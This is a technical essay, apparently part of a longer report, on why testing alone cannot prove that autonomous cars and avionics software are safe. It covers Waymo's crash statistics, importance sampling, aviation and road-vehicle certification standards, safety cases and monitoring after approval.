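For civil airliners, the requirement engineers quote most often is fewer than 10^−9 catastrophic failures per hour (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993, *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*). Even if a system meets this target, there is about a 10% chance that it will fail catastrophically in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating that a system meets the target takes 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340 years of continuous flight by 1,000 aircraft.

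Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a target ten times stricter, a failure probability of 10^−9 for a ten-hour flight. They calculate that with 10,000 copies of the system running continuously, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear.

One shortcut is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one experimental program, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, a program that reads ten inputs a second would meet the target after 23 fixes. But testers would need about 340,000 years to find the 23rd bug, because each bug is rarer than the last.

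The other shortcut is to have three teams write the program separately and let the versions vote. If each version fails on one input in a million, independently of the others, two or more fail together on only about 3 inputs in 10^12. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Some inputs are harder to handle, whoever writes the code. If two versions shared a failure that occurs once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably not reveal it.

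Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar limit by asking what a tester should expect to happen next. If the tester starts with no opinion about the failure rate and then sees t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of another t hours without one is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 without one is 50%. The tester can be 95% confident only about the next 53 hours. A tester who starts with a strong opinion can reach a stronger conclusion, but most of it comes from that opinion. In Littlewood and Strigini's example, someone who wants a 50% chance that a system will survive a million hours, but can test it for only a thousand, essentially has to believe in those odds before the test begins.

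### 275 million miles

Cars have an easier target because human drivers fail much more often than airliners do. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) uses the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Driverless cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A hundred cars averaging 25 mph around the clock would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

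One death during the test would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two would raise it to about 580 million. Measuring the death rate to within 20%, instead of just showing that it is below a limit, requires observing about 96 deaths. For a car as safe as a human driver, that means 8.8 billion miles. A car five times safer would need five times the distance.

Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths. By the same rule, a car would need to drive only 4 million miles without an injury to show that it matches the rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. Real cars won't have perfect records, so Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving alone can't establish a car's safety before it goes on sale, at least for deaths and injuries.

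### Waymo's record

Waymo has since driven almost that distance, although it did so by carrying passengers. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in five metropolitan areas. It compares its crashes, whoever was at fault, with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. The approximate counts below follow from its published percentages and differences:

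| Outcome of the crash | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,020 | 183 | 82% fewer |
| An airbag opens in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% fewer |

Even the last row is informative. A count of three crashes is consistent with a true average of anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8, all far below 58.

The human figures take more work to calculate than Waymo's own. Waymo starts with police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates, and keeps only passenger vehicles on surface streets. It then gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, since busy districts have more crashes per mile. It also counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because a collision between two human-driven cars involves two vehicles from the human group, while a collision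 between a Waymo and a human-driven car adds only one to Waymo's count. Comparing Waymo's crashed vehicles with the number of human crashes would make Waymo look nearly twice as bad as it is.

Drivers often don't report minor crashes, so Waymo raises the injury crash rate for human drivers to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are never reported to the police. This estimate is national and may be wrong for a particular city. Without the adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't adjust the rates for crashes that deploy airbags or cause serious injuries.

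Other choices are harder to check. The benchmark doesn't adjust for the time of day, and it includes drunk and distracted drivers. Such a benchmark is reasonable for measuring the effect of replacing today's drivers, but it doesn't show how Waymo compares with a sober, attentive driver. The comparison also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo, because police records don't count untouched vehicles. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes one such crash. A Waymo stopped in a freeway lane near the Golden Gate Bridge, and an SUV steering around it hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below.

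Peer-reviewed work covering fewer miles supports the main result. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covered 56.7 million miles and found 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections than the human benchmark, with a 95% confidence interval from 87% to 99%. Waymo conducted the study and supplied the mileage.

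The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research organisation, independently compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). It used the crash reports that driverless-car companies filed from 2021 to 2024, keeping only crashes that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers. Their crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where there was little data.

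Comparing Waymo with human drivers requires judging which crashes a person would have reported, and the two may not have driven on similar streets. Jacobs notes in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* that half of Waymo's crashes in the study happened on streets with limits below 25 mph, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Crashes on slower streets tend to be milder. But the bias would have to be very large to cancel an 80% reduction in injuries, and the insurance institute's own figure for injury crashes was an 81% reduction.

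### Deaths are still too rare

The L.A. Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) describes three fatal crashes that involved a Waymo: a multi-vehicle collision in San Francisco, a collision with a motorcyclist in Arizona in 2025, and a crash in Dallas in August 2026 that killed a pedestrian. Waymo didn't appear to be at fault in any of them. The Dallas crash came after June, so only the other two fall within the 271.3 million miles.

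At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have about three deaths over that distance. The 95% interval for Waymo's count of two runs from 0.24 to 7.2, so its true rate could be anywhere from less than a tenth of the human rate to more than double it. This comparison is also rough because the human figure includes deaths on all American roads, including the freeways and country roads that Waymo's own comparison leaves out.

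The human death rate includes deaths in crashes where the other driver was at fault, so counting only the deaths that Waymo caused would favour Waymo. It has apparently caused none, so the 3/n rule would give an upper limit of 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, almost exactly the human rate. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough to detect a significant difference in deaths, and reports them together with serious injuries.

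The large fall in serious injuries makes a fall in deaths likely. But it can't rule out a rare fault that causes a few unusually deadly crashes, such as one that appears only at high speed.

### Testing the dangerous miles more often

Almost all ordinary miles are uneventful, so most of a road test is spent on situations that any car could handle. Importance sampling reduces this waste by making dangerous situations more common in simulation and then correcting for the change. Engineers draw N runs from a density q(x) instead of the real-traffic density p(x) and, in the notation of the previous section, estimate the failure probability as

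P_fail ≈ (1/N) × the sum of 1{f(x) ∉ ψ} · p(x)/q(x) over all N runs.

The ratio p/q gives each failure less weight if the simulation made it more likely than it is on the road.

Suppose someone steps out from behind a van on one approach in 10,000, and the car hits them in 1% of those cases. The true failure probability is one in a million. Random simulation would need 50 million runs to produce about 50 collisions. If the engineers make someone step out in half of all runs, they need only 10,000. Each collision gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, and

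50 × 0.0002 / 10,000 = 10^−6,

which is the right answer from 5,000 times fewer runs.

On a real street, many people and vehicles move at once, so q is hard to choose by hand. Feng and colleagues (2023) used reinforcement learning to control the simulated traffic around the car. Their method, dense reinforcement learning, trains on the safety-critical moments and discards the uneventful ones, which would otherwise overwhelm the useful data.

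In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), including Feng, tested the open-source driving system Autoware.Universe in simulation and on a test track. The system showed 6 of 14 basic driving skills and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. The tests also uncovered previously unknown dangerous scenarios. But a few thousand miles of ordinary driving would have revealed such a high crash rate, so this result is weak evidence that the approach can confirm that a safe car is safe.

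Importance sampling also takes p as given. If people step out on one approach in 1,000, the true failure probability in the example is ten times higher. The simulated collisions would be the same, so more runs would not reveal the mistake. Someone has to measure how often people step out on the streets where the car will drive.

A poor choice of q can hide failures even when p is right. Suppose the same car also hits one pedestrian in 100,000 on approaches where nobody steps out from behind a van, because its network mistakes the pedestrian for part of a wall. The true failure probability is then about 11 in a million. Only 5,000 of the 10,000 runs are approaches of this kind, and there is a 95% chance that none of them contains such a collision. In that case, the engineers would report a failure probability of one in a million, with a narrow margin of error, which is too low by a factor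 of eleven.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011) acknowledge in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, which looks back on their earlier paper, that cheaper computing has made very long simulated tests feasible. They argue that the main doubts are then about the software that runs the tests and decides which ones passed, rather than the number of tests. If a simulator fails to register one collision in ten, the car's measured collision rate will be 10% too low, however many tests are run.

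### Old miles and new software

The 3/n rule assumes that every mile carries the same risk and that failures are independent. Waymo's closed-lane recall includes a clear exception, in which seven of its cars drove into construction zones in the Bay Area on a single day. A fault in shared software can affect the whole fleet at once, whereas a human driver's mistake usually affects one car. When failures come in clusters after long quiet periods, the average failure rate is much less certain than the usual formulas suggest.

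Waymo's figures also pool every version of its software. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had driven 170.7 million miles by the end of 2025, so more than a third of the total miles were driven in the first half of 2026. If each release stayed on the road for two months at the 2026 pace, it would drive about 33 million miles. Over that distance, human drivers would have about 126 injury crashes and Waymo about 22, which is enough to compare the two rates. For deaths, even a release with none would only show that its rate is below 9 per 100 million miles, which is eight times the human rate.

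Waymo replies that pooling data across software versions is normal in car safety research, and that recent versions account for most of the data because the fleet has grown. It uses a separate process to approve each release. These points are fair, but the pooled figure is an average over past versions, so it doesn't measure the safety of the version passengers ride in now.

Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that there is no limit to how much damage a bad fix can do. They also considered how far a good history supports the next product. If n products from the same process have all met their target, and the observer started with no opinion, the probability that the next one will is

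(n + 1)/(n + 2).

After ten successful releases, this is 92%. The formula treats all releases as equally risky, so it doesn't distinguish a release that corrects a map from one that retrains a neural network.

New places raise the same problem. In Waymo's benchmark, human drivers' injury crash rates range from 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco, while Waymo's rates in those cities are 0.56 and 0.67. This is encouraging for similar cities. But none of the cities in the comparison gets much snow, and the benchmark excludes freeways, so the record provides little evidence about driving on freeways or in a Minneapolis winter.

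The traffic can change even if the car and the city stay the same. Understanding AI reviewed 78 Waymo crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. The number of such crashes depends on how human drivers respond to a cautious car, and it could fall as they get used to Waymos or as Waymos replace more of the human-driven cars behind them.

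### What engineers know before the first mile

One reply to Kalra and Paddock is that engineers already know something about a car before it goes on the road. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a system-safety mailing list, summarises work on how much a given number of safe miles adds to the confidence engineers already had. They can calculate this with conservative Bayesian inference, without having to state a belief about every possible failure rate.

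Let h be the human fatality rate, and suppose the engineers aimed for a rate g that is ten times lower. Before any driving, they have confidence c that they achieved g or better. The method assumes the least favourable distribution of belief that fits this statement: all of c sits exactly at g, and the rest sits just above h, where an unacceptable car is most likely to have a clean record. After n miles without a death, their confidence that the car is no worse than a human driver is at least

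c·e^(−gn) / (c·e^(−gn) + (1 − c)·e^(−hn)).

The number of clean miles needed to reach 95% depends heavily on c:

| Confidence before driving | Clean miles needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 76 million |
| 50% | 300 million |
| 10% | 524 million |

Engineers who start with 90% confidence need about 200 million fewer test miles than Kalra and Paddock's figure, but those who start with 50% need the full amount. The initial confidence therefore needs its own evidence. A proof of the braking rule, simulation, and tests of individual parts can each supply some of it.

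Engineers can also use the record of an earlier software version if they can justify confidence that the update did not make the system less safe. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) emphasises that an expert's claim about safety is almost never certain. The doubt can add more to the expected crash rate than the claimed rate does. If an engineer is 99% sure that an update keeps injury crashes at 0.67 per million miles, but there is a 1% chance of one every 1,000 miles, that 1% adds 10 injury crashes per million miles to the expected rate, more than twice the human benchmark.

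A short trial on a few cars can remove most of that doubt, because an update that bad has only a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 miles without injuring anyone. Less harmful updates take much longer to detect. An update that doubled the death rate from one to two per 100 million miles would have a 37% chance of completing 50 million miles without a death. The mailing-list post mentions later work on changes to a car or its use, but concludes that strong claims remain hard to prove.

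## What certifiers accept in place of a full proof

Certifiers have to decide whether an aircraft or a car may carry passengers, although nobody can prove the whole system safe or test it for long enough beforehand. They rely on a combination of tests, a few proofs, audits of the company and records from service. Proof contributes most where engineers can write down exactly what a component should do.

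### Tests tied to written requirements

DO-178C is the main standard for aircraft software in Europe and the United States. Engineers write down what the software must do, trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and test the code against the requirement. They also measure how much of the code the tests run. If no test runs a piece of code, a test or a requirement is missing, or the code shouldn't be there.

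Suppose the braking car had to meet this standard, and one requirement was to brake fully if a pedestrian is ahead and the distance is too short. At level A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Three tests are enough here, one with both conditions true and one with each condition true alone. These tests could still miss a fault that occurs only at 19.7 m/s.

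A supplement, DO-333, lets formal analysis replace some of these tests. A proof that the program commands full braking at every speed and distance where it should would also cover 19.7 m/s. The method must be sound, and engineers must justify its assumptions. They must still run some tests on the aircraft's computer, since a proof about the code may not hold when the code runs on that machine. Airbus had replaced some tests of the A380's software with proofs before the supplement appeared in 2011.

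Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* why a trained network fits this scheme badly. Engineers can write "detect every pedestrian within 35 m" as a requirement, but no particular weight implements it, so they have nothing to trace it to. Code coverage is no more useful here than neuron coverage. The program performs essentially the same multiplications and additions for every image, so a single test can reach 100% coverage.

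### Learning assurance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposes to check the data and the training as well as the finished network, an approach it calls learning assurance. In its 2024 concept paper, EASA asks for a test set that shares no data with the training set. Engineers would also test a vision system in conditions such as snow and fog, on images from outside its intended operating conditions, and on adversarial images designed to cause mistakes.

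EASA considers formal methods promising for showing robustness, but says they currently seem limited to local evaluations. The robustness proofs around single photographs are local in this sense. The paper also suggests using optimisation tools to find adversarial images and adding them to the training data, so a verification tool may be most useful when its proof fails and it produces such an image.

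Another objective is a limit on how much worse the network could perform in service than in training. One classical bound in the concept paper limits the difference between the two error rates, with probability at least 1 − δ, to

√((k ln(2n/k) + ln(1/δ)) / n).

Here n is the number of training examples, and k is the largest number of examples that networks of this design could label in every possible way. Suppose k is 13,000, about the number of weights in an ACAS Xu network, and δ is 5%. With a million training examples, the bound is 26 percentage points, and reducing it to one point would take about 1.6 billion. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose for large networks.

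Separate test data give a much tighter limit, because the size of the network no longer matters. By a standard inequality, about 15,000 independent test images are enough for a margin of one percentage point at the same confidence. But the test images must come from the same source as the images the network will process in service. One percentage point is also a very wide margin for an aircraft that is allowed at most one catastrophic failure in a billion hours.

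In a 2023 project, EASA and the avionics company Collins Aerospace applied formal methods to a smaller problem, a neural network that estimates how long a mechanical bearing will last. They obtained evidence about its stability, robustness and intended behaviour, but concluded that the tools need to scale better. The network supports maintenance on the ground, where engineers have time to question a wrong estimate.

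### Where the aviation rules stand

EASA's guidance is not yet binding. The agency proposed general specifications for trustworthy AI on 10 November 2025 (EASA, 2026). AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that the comment period closed in March and that the agency had not yet responded in September. A second proposal will adapt the specifications to particular areas of aviation. A draft third issue of the concept paper, released for comment in June 2026, extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and to operations where no human may be present.

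The joint European and American standard, ED-324/ARP6983, is also late. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), the two bodies writing it, were aiming for June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December and supporting reports due in June 2027.

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the draft adds a development process for the trained model before the usual software process. Engineers specify the component, manage its data, and train and verify the model. They then turn it into onboard code under the existing standards and check that it still performs as it did after training. DO-178C doesn't change, so DO-333 proofs should remain available for the code. Such a proof could show that the onboard computer calculates the network's output correctly, but not that the trained network will detect a runway.

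The first version covers only levels C and D, for software whose failure would have major or minor consequences. The committee hasn't agreed on guidance for levels A and B, where failures can kill people. EASA has also said it will initially exclude machine learning at those two levels.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started with individual applications. It agreed with Collins on how to certify, at level D, a small network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. Engineers can compare the network's answers with those of the slower conventional algorithm it replaces, but nobody has such an algorithm for recognising pedestrians. The FAA worries that the joint standard puts too much emphasis on how developers build a model and too little on the model they install. It wants evidence about that model's expected error, its sensitivity to small changes and how completely the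 data cover its inputs.

### Standards for road vehicles

Car makers use several standards because a car can hit someone without any part of it being broken:

| Standard | What it addresses | Example in the braking car | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Faults in electronics and software | A damaged memory chip changes the reported distance | Hazard analysis, fault-injection tests, code verification |
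| ISO 21448 | Hazards without a fault, including foreseeable misuse | Glare hides the pedestrian from a working camera | Scenario tests, simulation, road driving |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety of AI components | The training images contain too few wheelchair users | Data analysis, model tests, a safety argument |
| UL 4600 | The safety case for the whole automated vehicle | The tests cover standing pedestrians, but the argument assumes they cover running ones too | Claims linked to evidence, independent assessment |

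Proof has a small official role in these standards. ISO 26262 recommends formal verification of software units at its two strictest levels, but recommends testing against requirements more strongly. This preference is reasonable for ordinary control code, which engineers can both test and prove correct.

ISO 21448 divides scenarios into known and unknown, and into hazardous and not hazardous. Engineers look for unknown hazardous scenarios, then reduce the risk from those they find. If a test drive shows that the camera misses pedestrians when the sun is low, they might improve the camera or keep the car off the road at that time of day. Deciding when to stop looking is difficult because nobody can count the unknown scenarios that remain.

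### Approval of automated vehicles

The UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026 (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The rules consist of a UN Regulation for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale, and a Global Technical Regulation that other countries, including the United States, can adapt into their own law.

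The Regulation isn't in force yet. The United Nations (2026) gave notice on 30 July that the Regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the participating countries and organisations object within six months. The earliest date is therefore the end of January 2027.

The UN Regulation and the Global Technical Regulation (GTR) on automated driving systems both require the system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) notes that they prescribe no fixed set of tests. The manufacturer presents a safety case and shows that it has an organised process for managing safety. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists simulation, track tests and real-world tests as the required kinds of validation, followed by monitoring and reporting once the vehicles are in use.

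An authority doesn't have to accept the manufacturer's evidence as it stands. Under the draft rules, authorities would assess whether a simulator is suitable and could demand demonstrations, audits or more tests, according to a law firm's account, Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). How strictly they do this will depend partly on a separate guidance document, which GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) describes as a way to make authorities apply the rules consistently. The European Union's existing rules for fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, already combine tests with documents in which the manufacturer argues that there is no unreasonable risk.

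The UK's Automated Vehicles Act, which became law in May 2024, uses a similar benchmark, the careful and competent human driver. Before the government authorises a self-driving car, a company must accept legal responsibility for how the car drives. Secondary rules will determine much of the evidence companies must supply. In 2025 the government planned to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027.

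US federal regulators rely much more on what happens after a car reaches the road. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal standards for equipment such as brakes and lights. NHTSA collects crash reports, investigates defects and can order recalls, but it doesn't approve driving software in advance. States can add their own conditions, as California did when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. A paper that NHTSA submitted to the UN working group in October, listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), includes safety cases, work zones and continuous monitoring among its potential chapters, but that is still far from a federal requirement.

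None of these rules requires a proof that the car never hits anyone, though a manufacturer could include a proof like the small braking one in its safety case.

### A safety case for a car that brakes for pedestrians

A safety case consists of claims, the evidence for them, and arguments that connect the two. Engineers often draw it as a tree, with the main claim at the top. Sivakumar, Belle and colleagues complain in *I came, I saw, I certified* (2024) that research on machine learning seldom includes a complete safety case.

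SMIRK is an exception, and it closely resembles the braking car. It is an open research system that brakes for pedestrians in a simulator, built by Markus Borg and colleagues in Sweden. A radar detects objects on a collision course, and a neural network checks the camera image to determine whether the object is a pedestrian. Another learned component rejects images that look too different from the training data. The safety case covers the network, and its main steps are roughly these:

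| Claim | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| The car should brake if, and only if, it is about to hit a pedestrian | Judgement, based on a hazard analysis |
| The network must therefore recognise the pedestrian whenever the radar predicts a collision within four seconds | Judgement about the design |
| Recognising 93% of pedestrians within 80 m is enough, with further limits on missed images, false alarms and position errors | Judgement |
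| The images cover the intended road, light and pedestrians | Judgement about simulated data |
| The network meets its limits on images kept out of training | Simulation |
| The complete system brakes when it should | Simulation |

No step relies on proof or road data. That is acceptable for a research system that exists only in a simulator, but a real car would also need evidence that the simulator's images and brakes resemble the car's.

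How much safety the 93% target provides depends on a judgement about whether the network's misses are independent from one image to the next. At 20 m/s, the car in the running example needs 35 m to stop, so it must recognise a pedestrian first seen at 80 m within the next 45 m. It covers that distance in 2.25 seconds, enough for about 22 images at SMIRK's rate of ten a second. If the network missed 7% of images independently, it would miss all 22 about once in 10^25 approaches. But a network that misses a dark coat in one image will probably miss it in the next. In the worst case, it could meet the 93% target and still miss 7% of pedestrians in all 22 images.

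SMIRK's developers partly deal with this by requiring that, in 99% of five-image sequences, the network miss a pedestrian at most once. The remaining 1% of sequences could still all show the same few people.

The braking proof could replace some of the judgement here. SMIRK's requirements allow a position error of 50 cm, so the car would start braking at a reported distance of 35.5 m. Engineers would then need test evidence only that the network detects the pedestrian by that distance.

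Companies with vehicles on real roads publish less. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks in Texas, has published the claims in its safety case framework, but outsiders can't check most of the evidence for them.

### Objections to safety cases

Nancy Leveson, a system-safety researcher at MIT, argued in 2011 that safety cases encourage confirmation bias. Engineers who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. She would rather they look for ways it could cause harm.

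The best-known example of a flawed safety case is that of the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The official inquiry found that the team behind the safety case had largely assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had left many hazards unresolved. A competent review could have found the danger before the accident.

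Defenders of safety cases reply that the Nimrod's was badly done, and that engineers can make searching for errors part of the method. For each claim, engineers write down reasons it might be false, called defeaters, and try to rule them out. One defeater for the claim "the network recognises 93% of pedestrians" is that the test images contain no children. Looking for defeaters helps, but people may overlook the same possibilities then as when they made the argument. Sivakumar and colleagues find that researchers use terms such as "defeater" and "doubt" inconsistently, which makes it harder to check that a review has covered every kind of gap.

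Small doubts also add up. If a case depends on 20 independent claims and engineers are 99% sure of each, they can be only about 82% sure that all 20 are true. A reviewer who checks the branches one at a time could approve every one without noticing how weak the whole case is.

Another objection is that some safety claims can't be measured. A car may be required to be "as safe as a competent and careful driver", but there is no agreed crash rate for such drivers. If their death rate were half the US average, a company would need about 550 million miles without a death to show, by the 3/n rule, that its cars match them. Authorities can more easily check specific behaviour, such as whether the car slows down beside a parked van, but someone has to judge whether those checks are enough to show that the car drives carefully.

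Manufacturers also write their own safety cases, choose most of the tests and hold most of the data. The usual safeguards are independent assessment, audits and extra tests. Under the UK Act, a company that withholds safety information or gives false information can face criminal charges. These measures work only if the authority has people who can find the weak step in a long argument. Sivakumar and colleagues mention a 200-page preliminary safety case for tracking aircraft on the ground at airports. EASA advises aviation authorities to ask what they can review themselves and what needs independent assessment.

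Leaving the work to the authority would cause other problems, because the manufacturer knows its system best and a fixed public test would reward cars for doing well on that test. The UN approach seems a sensible compromise, provided that authorities use their power to demand more evidence.

### Monitoring after approval

Approval usually rests on assumptions that only real-world use can test properly, such as how often people step out from behind vans. UL 4600 therefore links claims to safety performance indicators, which are measurements with set limits. If a measurement crosses its limit, the claim is in doubt even if nobody has been hurt.

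The perception contract could be one such claim. Suppose the safety case assumes that the reported distance is off by more than 2 m on at most 1% of approaches to a pedestrian. If engineers review 1,000 approaches and find errors that large on 25 of them, the assumption is almost certainly wrong, because at a rate of 1%, fewer than one in 10,000 such reviews would find 25 or more. The company can then restrict the car or retrain the network before there is a collision.

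Monitoring also has to cover changes to the system and its surroundings. Under EASA's 2024 guidance, a network approved for one airport may need new data and new tests before it can be used at another. The agency doesn't yet accept networks that keep learning in operation. ISO 26262 requires engineers to update a car's safety case when the system changes, since otherwise the approved case no longer describes the car in use. Sivakumar and colleagues note that manual updates are a burden for teams that release software often.

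Monitoring detects problems after they occur, so passengers and other road users bear some of the risk while engineers collect evidence, as happened during Waymo's repeated closed-lane incidents.

Some failures go unrecorded. When a camera misses a pedestrian, for example, engineers can find out only from another source, such as a radar or a person who reviews the recording.
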